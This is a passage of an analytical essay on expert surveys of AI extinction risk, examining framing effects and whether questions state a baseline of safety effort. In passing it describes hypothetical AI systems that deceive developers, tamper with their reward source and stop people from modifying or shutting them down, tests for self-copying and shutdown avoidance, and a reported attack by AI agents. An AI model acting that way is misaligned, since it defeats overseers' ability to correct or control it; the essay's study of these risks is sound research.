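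AI Impacts' FAQ on its methods includes a response to the experiment by Katja Grace. The worry is that ESPAI respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny, perhaps because being asked for a probability makes them think of whole numbers. Grace argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant tiny numbers. She accepts that many 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

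This answers the worry about rounding well, but the worry about anchoring less well. A respondent who rounds already has a number in mind when she reaches the answer box, whereas one who anchors makes up a number there, and a scale from 0 to 100 could easily lead her to 5% or even 20%.

Grace also argues that if comparisons with rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable AI would give lower estimates than their colleagues, since they have had more time to come across such comparisons. But their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. Selection may explain part of this, because people who already consider AI dangerous have more reason to think about it.

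Superforecasters may be a better test, because they are used to very small probabilities. They put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, so they were willing to give tiny answers. Their 0.38% for 2100 is still about 57,000 times higher than 1 in 15 million. Grace adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable.

### Dates for human-level AI

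ESPAI includes its own framing experiments, mainly in the questions about when AI will reach various milestones. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents a fixed-years format, in which they estimated the probability of reaching a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got a fixed-probabilities format and estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with consistent beliefs would describe the same probability curve in either format. But in 2023 the fixed-years group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

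Because respondents were assigned to groups at random and both formats ask for the same information, this is clearly a framing effect. Another comparison in the survey produces a much larger gap that is harder to interpret. HLMI covers every task, and full automation of labour covers every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should become possible no later than HLMI, but respondents in every round put it decades later. The table gives the years by which they saw an even chance of each, with the 2024 figures as Portfolio reports them.

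| Survey round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues would call the gap a framing effect only insofar as the two questions are about the same event. Only the HLMI question included the instruction about scientific disruption, and the questions leading up to each one also differed. Respondents to the occupations question first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which presumably made them think about obstacles.

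Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question. The survey told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American policy institute RAND, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Language models did most of the drafting, but human researchers reviewed and fact-checked the report. If they could read the question this way, respondents could too, and part of the gap would then come from a difference in what people thought the questions meant.

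Some of the instability in the dates comes from the analysis. AI Impacts has to fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that these steps involve judgement calls. The extinction questions avoid this problem because each respondent enters one number.

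Even the dates carry some information. Sarma and colleagues find that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years within a single definition, but that the overall trend towards earlier dates is robust. In 2023, the estimate for HLMI was 34 years away even in the question format that gave later dates, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. The change in opinion was therefore large enough to detect despite the framing effect.

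### How steady the extinction answers are

The answers about extinction vary much less with the wording. The table compares the 2023 results for the three versions of ESPAI's extinction question and for the long-run question.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Deadline | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
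| Long-run, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Because respondents favour round numbers, medians can exaggerate a small shift, as they may have done between 2023 and 2024. The control question's median is twice the general question's, but the share who answered at least 10% is only four percentage points higher. The median can also stay the same while opinion changes. If everyone who gave 10% or more on the general question had doubled their answer, capped at 100%, the median would still have been 5%, but the mean would have risen sharply.

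The means are more informative. Kauk gives the standard deviation of answers to the general question as 23 percentage points. With 1,321 respondents, the standard error of the mean (the typical error due to chance) is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points. If answers to the control question had a similar spread, the standard error of the difference between the two means is about 1.1 points. The difference is 3.2 points, almost three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean was 1.8 points lower with the deadline, which could be due to chance, but the six-point fall in the share answering at least 10% is harder to attribute to chance.

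These differences are tiny compared with a factor of 750,000. But the three versions are nearly identical, and none of them changes the answer format or mentions other rare events, so their similar results are little evidence of how researchers would answer in the "1 in X" format.

The three versions also differ slightly in meaning. Adding a deadline can't raise a consistent respondent's answer, and the average did fall. The control question covers fewer disasters, so its answers should have been lower too, but they were higher, perhaps because a specific cause makes the disaster easier to picture. The framing effect may therefore be larger than 3.2 points, because it also offset the expected drop.

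Answers to the long-run question suggest a larger effect. It assumes HLMI and covers a broader category of "extremely bad" outcomes, both of which should raise the answers, but its mean was only a little over half that of the general question. The format may be responsible, because respondents had to take every point they gave to "extremely bad" from a better outcome. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, because AI less capable than HLMI might also cause extinction, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

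At least one change to the survey made little difference. In 2023, half of the people who answered the question about the priority of AI safety research saw an extra example, about bias in AI, and their answers were much the same as the other half's.

### Critics of the whole exercise

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 ESPAI questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking them promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI will be built, because people could use almost any answer to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and noted that the survey doesn't ask them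 to justify their predictions. He would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

The objection about the HLMI assumption applies only to the long-run question, since the three extinction questions don't include it. The long-run question also had the lowest mean of the four, so there is little sign that the assumption frightened people into giving high answers.

Dietterich has a stronger point about the effect of bringing up extinction at all. Portfolio reports that when a different survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This suggests that most researchers wouldn't have raised the subject themselves. Portfolio notes that the finding doesn't contradict the ESPAI results, because someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other things.

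Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI would be capable of, or when. His complaint is at least as good a reason to add these details to the question as to stop asking it.

Another critic argues on more theoretical grounds that unprecedented catastrophes have no canonical probability, meaning one that stays much the same across all reasonable scientific theories, given the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid wiping us out is canonical, although nobody has ever seen such an impact, because astronomers agree about how orbits work and each new observation narrows the range of answers. But people disagree about the mechanism by which AI would cause a catastrophe.

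Bayes' rule shows why more evidence might not settle the disagreement. Suppose theory A holds that AI systems will learn to deceive their developers, making disaster likely, and theory B holds that institutions will keep AI safe. Then

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E|A) / P(E|B)]

Here E is the evidence so far, and the last term is how much better A predicts E than B does. If both theories predict E equally well, this term is 1 and the evidence leaves everyone's confidence in A and B unchanged. In that case, if the risk is 50% under A and 1% under B, someone who started 80% confident in A should still put the risk at about 40%, and someone who started 20% confident should still put it at about 11%.

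The critic adds that new evidence can even widen people's disagreement. If an AI model finds many unknown software flaws, one person may see a step towards disaster and another a chance to fix the flaws.

A reader objected that we can learn a lot about the danger from what we already know about algorithms, economics and politics, just as astronomers on a planet that no meteor had ever hit would know what to expect if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching. The critic replied that the astronomers would understand how meteors work, whereas people dispute how an AI disaster would happen. But the two theories probably don't fit the evidence equally well. For example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seems a little more likely under A than under B, though someone who believes B could answer that institutions learn from such incidents.

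Even if the critic is right, the argument explains only why different people give different estimates, not why one person's estimate would depend on whether she answers as a percentage or as "1 in X". Theory B is also partly a forecast of safety effort, so people who favour different theories might disagree less about the remaining risk if a question specified how well institutions will work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no record of AI catastrophes like an insurer's record of accidents, and no accepted theory of them like the physics an astronomer calculates from. They therefore have to rely on subjective judgement, and nobody can measure how good they are at judging events this rare.

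Grace responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to rush a technology or regulate it carefully depends on guesses about its benefits and harms. When there is no trustworthy model, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

Sarma and colleagues agree that policymakers shouldn't treat forecasts as exact. They recommend using forecasts to work out which scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, so that governments can see what difference an action would make. Someone can therefore distrust precise numbers and still want questions to state their conditions.

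### A change of wording or a change of question

A framing effect occurs when presenting a question differently changes people's answers without changing what the question means. Changing the baseline level of safety effort changes the question itself. A respondent with consistent beliefs would give the same answer in either format, whether as 5% or as "1 in 20". But she might well answer 30% on one baseline and 3% on another, and both answers would correctly state her beliefs.

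Published estimates can differ for the same reason. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* lists two that look comparable. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time horizon. Marcus Williams's 70% covers three years and assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The 20-point gap is poor evidence that experts' numbers are noisy, because the two men were estimating different things. Neither figure is informative without its time frame and assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the chance of avoiding extinction for a limited period from the chance of avoiding it for good.

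The critics are right that stating the baseline would do little to make answers agree. Answers to the general question have a standard deviation of 23 points. If differences in baseline alone would produce a standard deviation of 5 points, and they are independent of all other causes, removing them would reduce the total only to √(23² − 5²), or about 22.4 points.

Averaging a large sample cancels out most of the random variation between respondents, but it doesn't correct a misreading they all share. If everyone assumed that safety work stops today, surveying a million people would give a very precise estimate of the risk without further safety work, instead of the risk the survey was meant to measure.

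Averaging the answers doesn't remove framing effects, because everyone who sees a question sees the same format. If percentages make people overestimate small risks, the mean of 16.2% is too high, and stating a baseline for safety effort in the question wouldn't correct that.

Comparisons between baselines may be more reliable than the individual numbers. Suppose the percentage format multiplies all of a respondent's estimates by ten. She puts the risk at 30% with no further safety effort and 3% with a large effort, but would have said 3% and 0.3% after careful thought. Either way, she thinks a large effort cuts the risk to a tenth. But the absolute reduction could be 27 percentage points or 2.7, and a government needs to know which to decide how much the effort is worth. It is also far from certain that a format would inflate every estimate in the same proportion.

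None of these framing experiments varied the baseline, and neither did the Harvard poll by Kestin and Soares, which gave everyone the same assumption.

The experiments therefore provide only indirect, mixed evidence about the baseline. If people's estimates can fall by a factor of 750,000 after they read about lightning and answer in a new format, a sentence about regulation could presumably change them too, perhaps just by reminding people of it. But the 100-year deadline had little effect on researchers' answers. They may have thought most of the danger lies within the century, or they may have paid little attention to the extra words, in which case they could also overlook a sentence about safety effort.

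## Whether the missing baseline changes the answers

A missing baseline affects a survey's results only if respondents assume different levels of safety effort and their answers depend on the level they assume. Researchers have collected evidence on both points, mostly in studies of other questions.

### What XPT forecasters wrote about the human response

Each XPT team summarised its members' main arguments for their forecasts, and the summaries on AI show open disagreement about safety effort. In one team, the optimists mostly thought that "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk". A member of another team could imagine laws steering AI research in safer directions in the countries where most AI researchers want to live. Some forecasters thought breakthroughs might come because AI safety is a popular research topic. They added that people tend to underrate defence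 when they have no past cases to go by.

Other forecasters expected much less. One team thought safety research wasn't keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and cited an earlier tournament in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. Another team worried that people would discount the threat because it sounds strange, or neglect it because they have nearer dangers to think about, such as cancer and car accidents.

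The optimists' argument depends on warning signs, because governments can regulate AI in response to a risk only if they notice it in time. One team pointed out that companies and society might not be prepared if developers unexpectedly got human-level AI just by making a model four times larger. Another team considered an AI system that tampers with the source of its own reward. People who noticed would probably try to modify it or shut it down, but the system could foresee this and stop them. So forecasters may disagree about whether an early incident would start a successful response or come too late for one.

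These reasons show that at least some participants included the human response in their estimates, as an unconditional estimate requires, but not how many did or how much it changed their numbers. A team summary is a collection of arguments, and a forecaster who never mentioned regulation may have assumed it would happen or left it out of the estimate.

It also matters why two people assume different levels of effort. If both are trying to predict what will actually happen, and one expects strict laws while the other expects none, they are answering the same question and disagree about politics. But if one of them ignores laws because she thinks the question is only about the technology, they are answering different questions. The XPT summaries record plenty of disagreement about politics, but they can't show how many people read the question as being only about the technology, because someone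 who thought laws were irrelevant would have had little reason to write about them.

Some participants may have taken their baseline from someone else's estimate. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, of which four were 5% and one was 10%. A participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% suspected that many others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and hadn't wanted to go above it. But Ord had already factored in the response to the risk that he expects. A forecaster who starts from his 10% and lowers it to 5% because she expects governments to act counts part of that response twice.

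### Two groups that disagreed about society's response

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the XPT with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical about the risk from AI; nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, who were concerned about the risk, were all domain experts referred by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

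The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. One of the key drivers of the groups' disagreement, according to the institute, is "how adequately they expect society to respond to dangers from advanced AI". The groups also differed in their expectations about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, and how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone.

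This is fairly direct evidence that forecasters expect different levels of safety effort, but the institute doesn't say how much of the gap between the groups this difference explains. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose both groups thought the risk was 40% if society responds inadequately and zero if it responds well. The concerned group's 20% would then imply a 50% chance of an inadequate response, and the sceptics' 0.12% would imply a chance of only 0.3%. Hardly anyone could be that confident in governments and companies. If the four drivers instead contributed equal factors to the roughly 170-fold gap, each would account for a factor of about 3.6 (3.6⁴ ≈ 170). The equal split is arbitrary, but even then expectations about the response would matter a good deal.

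The groups' expectations about when AI will surpass humans are also hard to separate from their expectations about how society will respond. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A sceptic could therefore think that governments respond slowly and still expect them to respond in time, because society would have about four more centuries to prepare.

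Near-term events explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close the gap by only about 5%. The sceptics generally said that real demonstrations of this kind would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. People who would change their minds after such a demonstration may well expect legislators to do the same, though the institute didn't report in its summary whether the sceptics thought so.

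A commenter on the results noticed that the concerned participants began the summary of their own position with the point that "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". The sceptics left this point out when they summarised the concerned group's position, although the institute judged that each side had generally described the other's arguments well. An adequate response from society is presumably one of the things that have to go right. The two groups may therefore have had different ideas of what happens by default, with one assuming that people avoid disaster unless something unusual happens and the other that they avoid it only through unusual effort.

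### Why the spread of answers proves little

The wide variation in answers to ESPAI's general extinction question doesn't necessarily mean that respondents read the question differently. Kauk gave the same wording to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their answers varied much less.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
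| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Part of the difference arises because Kauk asked each model the question five times and averaged the answers. The study's reliability figures imply that about 54% of the variance in single answers comes from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest from chance variation between runs. Averaging five runs leaves 0.54 + 0.46/5, or 63%, of that variance. Single answers would therefore have had a standard deviation of roughly 4.6/√0.63, or 5.8 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

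So a question with no stated baseline can get answers that mostly agree. But language models are a poor comparison group, because they learn from much of the same text. Kauk thinks they probably repeat published expert polls, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Their agreement also doesn't show that they share a baseline. If the models have blended estimates with different baselines, such as Ord's and Shah's, their 10% estimate has no particular baseline.

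The models also answered more questions than the researchers did. They gave a 90% confidence range for the probability and chose the most likely cause of the disaster from four options. One option was competition that drives companies to release unsafe systems, and another was accidents at organisations with a weak safety culture. These options may have introduced the idea that people can neglect safety, which the plain ESPAI question doesn't mention. But the models chose the difficulty of controlling AI in 88% of their answers.

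Among the researchers, differences in baseline could produce a fairly wide spread on their own. Suppose everyone held the beliefs in the invented example from the first section, in which the risk is 30% with no further effort, 12% with present effort and 3% with a large effort. If a third of respondents assumed each level, the mean would be 15% and the standard deviation would be

√[((30 − 15)² + (12 − 15)² + (3 − 15)²) / 3] ≈ 11.2 points

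That standard deviation is about half of the ESPAI figure, so the variance, which is its square, is about a quarter as large. The example also doesn't explain the highest answers, since nobody in it would answer 70% on any baseline.

Differences in beliefs about danger could produce the whole spread on their own. If everyone assumed present levels of safety effort, but half thought the danger was imaginary and answered 0% while the other half answered 46%, the standard deviation would be 23 points. The spread alone doesn't show whether respondents differed mainly in their beliefs about danger or in the baseline they assumed.

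#### Unfamiliarity with the subject

Some respondents may not know much about the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, and asked how well they knew various terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 63% for "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The participants least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas.

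Field also asked whether respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", a belief closely related to safety effort. Thirty-five percent agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Someone who agrees with the statement thinks an effective response is always available and easy. She may give a low estimate of extinction risk without considering laws or safety research, because she doesn't think anyone will need them. Changing the baseline would then hardly affect her answer, but learning why safety researchers expect some systems to resist being switched off might change it a lot.

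The survey can't show that unfamiliarity causes low estimates, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample was also small, about one in ten of the people Field contacted, and he recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between how much people in their Harvard audience had already heard about AI risk and the estimates those people gave before the talk. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so the least interested people were probably missing.

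Researchers can sometimes test whether forecasts differ because forecasters lack shared information by giving everyone the same information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasters who estimated the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak, then saw each other's forecasts and the results of a randomised trial on whether language models help people with laboratory work. Their forecasts then fell within a notably narrower range. Some forecasters may have moved towards the group simply because they saw what it thought. Still, participants' forecasts about AI did not converge in this way after months of discussion in the XPT or weeks in the adversarial collaboration, perhaps because there was no comparable trial to show them.

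### The same experts under two scenarios

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to ask about AI risk at two stated levels of safety effort. Between September and November 2025, the study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

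For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how bad they thought the harm would be over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. The business as usual scenario "assumes organizations & governments continue their existing practices" and that they "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". The pragmatic mitigations scenario "assumes organizations & governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address ...".

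Under business as usual, the experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, only five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed above 5%. The table gives both figures for five risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
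|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems gain abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries race each other and release unsafe systems.

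So stating a different baseline cut these estimates by about 40% to 60%. Ord's figures for existential risk from all causes show a similar drop, falling by half from business as usual to the response he expects. The similarity may be a coincidence, since he was estimating a far worse outcome over a century.

Expected severity also fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, and every fall was statistically significant. Some experts explained why the mitigations wouldn't help more. One wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes power centralisation hard to reverse with technical measures alone. Another expected large models and their data centres to keep consuming energy and putting pressure on resources.

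#### What counted as a catastrophe

These percentages are far higher than most estimates of extinction risk, mainly because the definition of catastrophe is much broader. It covers more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to intangibles such as democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Forecasting tournaments that asked how likely it was that some 800 million people would die by 2030 got estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35%.

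The broad definition makes it difficult to apply the results to extinction. An expert who pictures catastrophe as $100 billion in losses from fraud and hacking can reasonably expect better security to prevent much of it. She might expect the same measures to do nothing against an AI system that outwits everyone, or she might think modest precautions prevent the worst outcomes but not the everyday damage. Her estimate for extinction could therefore fall by a smaller or larger proportion than the table suggests.

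This is evidently the study that NDTV reported as putting the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% without more safeguards. The question did include that condition, but the experts gave a separate figure for each risk, and 18 of the risks reached 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a high probability that at least one such catastrophe will happen, because they didn't ask the experts for that probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

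#### How clear the two baselines were

Business as usual in this study is close to the "present effort frozen" baseline, but it leaves experts to decide some of what counts as present effort. A law that a parliament has passed but that is not yet in force could count as an existing practice or as an additional mitigation, and so could a company's promise to test its next model more carefully. Pragmatic mitigations are even vaguer. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that something more specific, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor respondents on a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. They acknowledge that experts may have pictured different sets of policies.

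Their discussion of the results shows how easily the two scenarios can be confused. The probability of catastrophe generally fell furthest, in percentage points, for the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, that the higher starting figures left more room to fall, or that mitigations might already be under way. But mitigations already under way arguably belong to existing practices. An expert who counted them only in the second scenario would have assumed less effort under business as usual than the wording implies, which would exaggerate the gap between the scenarios.

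The two scenarios also cover only a small part of the possible range of effort. Neither includes a treaty that halts development or a collapse of all safety work, and baselines that extreme would presumably change the answers more.

Even so, the study gives a rough idea of how much disagreement the missing baseline could cause. Suppose a survey asked about dangerous capabilities without stating a baseline, and half the experts assumed business as usual while the other half assumed pragmatic mitigations. If they otherwise agreed, half would answer 21.5% and half 12%, and the standard deviation would be a little under 5 points. This split would matter to anyone who wanted to know the average risk, but it would be hard to see in answers as scattered as ESPAI's.

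### The Harvard audience

Respondents to the Harvard poll, who were told to assume "largely unimpeded" development, gave a median answer in the 40–60% range before the talk, compared with 5% in ESPAI. About 180 people attended the talk in March 2026, and 129 completed the survey beforehand. The median comes from the 89 who completed it both before and after.

The poll had no comparison group, but a calculation suggests that the instruction explains only part of the gap and that most of it probably comes from other differences. Suppose a respondent would answer 5% to the plain question, which allows for any response from outsiders, and 50% if told that outsiders will largely leave the companies alone. Her 5% already covers the futures in which outsiders do so, so she can give those futures at most a 10% chance (5% divided by 50%). She must therefore be at least 90% sure that outsiders will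 substantially restrain the companies, and few people had grounds for that much confidence when ESPAI ran its survey in 2023.

People who attend a talk about extinction are likely to be more worried about it than the average AI researcher. Only 8 of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers, while 13 were retired and 22 worked outside both academia and science.

The answer format could also have raised the numbers. The lowest of the seven ranges, "Under 5%", was labeled "very unlikely or impossible", and the middle one, 40–60%, was labeled "roughly a coin flip". People who are unsure often pick the middle option on a scale, which here meant answering about 50%. The mean of 50.5% also depends on the ranges, because Kestin and Soares had to replace each one with its midpoint.

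After the hour-long talk, the median answer moved up to the 60–80% range and the mean rose by about 6 points to 56.9%. The instruction was identical both times, so a change in the stated baseline can't explain the rise. The talk may have made AI seem more dangerous, or it may have made companies' own safety work seem less likely to succeed, since the instruction doesn't say whether it will. Some people may also have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. In a comparison between different surveys, a shift of about 6 points would be easy to mistake for an effect of the baseline.

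### Biological risk with and without safeguards

A narrower study specified the safety measures much more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The survey then added conditions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

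| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on both AI models and the sale of genetic material | 0.4% |

Under these specific safeguards, governments would require the most advanced AI models to be proprietary so that nobody could download and alter them, and AI companies would protect the models against users' attempts to get around their restrictions. Major economies would also require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

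The last two rows of the table differ only in the safeguards, which lower the median estimate by about two-thirds. Without safeguards, the new AI ability adds 0.95 percentage points to the 0.3%, but only 0.1 with them, so the safeguards remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. These fractions are approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. The effect is still proportionally larger than in the Delphi study, even though the specified safeguards were quite modest.

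One reason may be that anyone who wants to make a virus from scratch has to get the genetic material from somewhere, and screening orders for it could stop an attack however much AI helped the attacker. There may be no equivalent point at which governments could stop a misaligned AI system, so respondents might expect comparable rules to reduce extinction risk much less. The outcomes are also defined differently, since an epidemic that kills 100,000 people falls far short of extinction.

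Stating conditions also helps when an unconditional estimate goes out of date, as ESPAI's 2024 figures may have done. Most participants in the institute's study thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, so their estimate of 0.3% for 2028 assumed relatively weak AI. But by April 2025 the institute and its partner SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. Anyone using the study after that had more reason to look at the experts' estimate of 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026. They couldn't have made that correction if the institute had collected only the unconditional estimate.

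### What repeated questions can and can't establish

In both the Delphi study and the biological-risk study, the same people estimated the risk at more than one level of safety effort, so differences between worried and unworried people can't account for the change in their estimates. The change shows that these experts believe safety effort reduces the risk, and roughly by how much.

But asking twice also encourages respondents to give different answers. An expert who puts a risk at 20% and then reads that governments and companies are making pragmatic efforts to reduce it can tell that her second estimate is expected to be lower. Repeating 20% would imply that the efforts are useless. Some experts may have lowered their estimates partly for that reason. Others may have stayed too close to their first number to avoid seeming inconsistent, which would have made the difference too small. In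 the Delphi study, seeing other experts' answers between rounds could have strengthened either tendency.

A respondent who sees only one version of a question has nothing to compare it with and might overlook a sentence about safety effort, as some ESPAI respondents may have overlooked the 100-year deadline. The effect of stating a baseline in an ordinary survey could therefore be smaller than the difference between the ratings one person gives to two scenarios in a row.

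The Delphi study also never asked its experts to estimate the risk without a scenario, so nobody knows whether those estimates would have been close to 21.5%, close to 12% or somewhere in between. If the experts would have assumed business as usual anyway, stating it in the question would not change their answers, even though their estimates depend heavily on safety effort. The biological-risk study did ask for an estimate with no conditions, but its questions about safeguards also assumed a new AI ability, so comparing the answers mixes the effect of the safeguards with the effect of that ability.

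None of these studies tested the baseline alone by randomly giving some members of a group the plain question and others the same question with a stated level of safety effort, and neither did the surveys and tournaments in the earlier sections.

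## How the questions could be worded

AI Impacts could measure the effect of the missing baseline by randomly assigning its respondents to differently worded extinction questions. The four versions below keep ESPAI's description of the disaster and change only the assumption about safety effort.

### Four versions of the extinction question

The all-things-considered version spells out the unconditional estimate:

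> People may try to reduce the risks from AI ...

The answer is a forecast of what will happen. A government could use it to decide how much to spend on preparing for an AI disaster, and anyone could compare it with Metaculus forecasts, which are also about the actual future. But the answer doesn't show what response to AI risk the person expects.

The frozen version holds effort at its level on a named date:

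> Assume that the laws and company safeguards in force on 1 October 2026 stay in ...

Respondents could be told to assume that safety effort stays at its level on a given date. Their answers would measure how much danger remains if people do no more than they were doing then, which a legislature needs to know when it decides whether existing rules are enough. This wording leaves unclear whether companies may use what researchers discover. For example, a better method of training models to be honest could count as a new safeguard or as ordinary engineering. The assumption also becomes harder to picture the further ahead respondents look, so the question would work better with a deadline, such as 2050.

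The trend version lets effort grow:

> Assume that spending on AI safety research, the strictness of company safeguards and the amount ...

A foundation could use the answer to judge whether the field is already growing fast enough without more of its money. This is the vaguest of the four versions, because strictness has no unit and few respondents know how much anything grew over five years. The answer also depends heavily on which period respondents extrapolate from. According to the Bloomberg article in Insider.gr, people who predict catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until their fears reached the wider public within about two months in 2026. Someone who extrapolates from the two years will expect much less future effort than someone who extrapolates from the two months. A survey could avoid some of these problems by using a single measured trend, such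 as the number of full-time safety researchers, but it would then have to specify what happens to regulation.

The strong-measures version describes a package:

> Assume that the following measures come into force in every country on 1 January 2028 ...

A government negotiating a treaty could compare this answer with the answer to the frozen version to see how much experts think the package would help. The comparison wouldn't show how much of that benefit experts attribute to each of the four measures. Respondents would also have to decide what "more capable" means and how well governments can enforce rules in every country. The figure of a fifth may also anchor their answers.

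Respondents would also have to guess how companies react. In the 2026 LEAP wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that panellists who expected government restrictions to come late thought voluntary restraint by the industry takes the place of state action. If state action also takes the place of voluntary restraint, companies that need a licence may drop precautions they used to take by choice, and the package would achieve less than it appears to.

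### Why "current effort" needs a date

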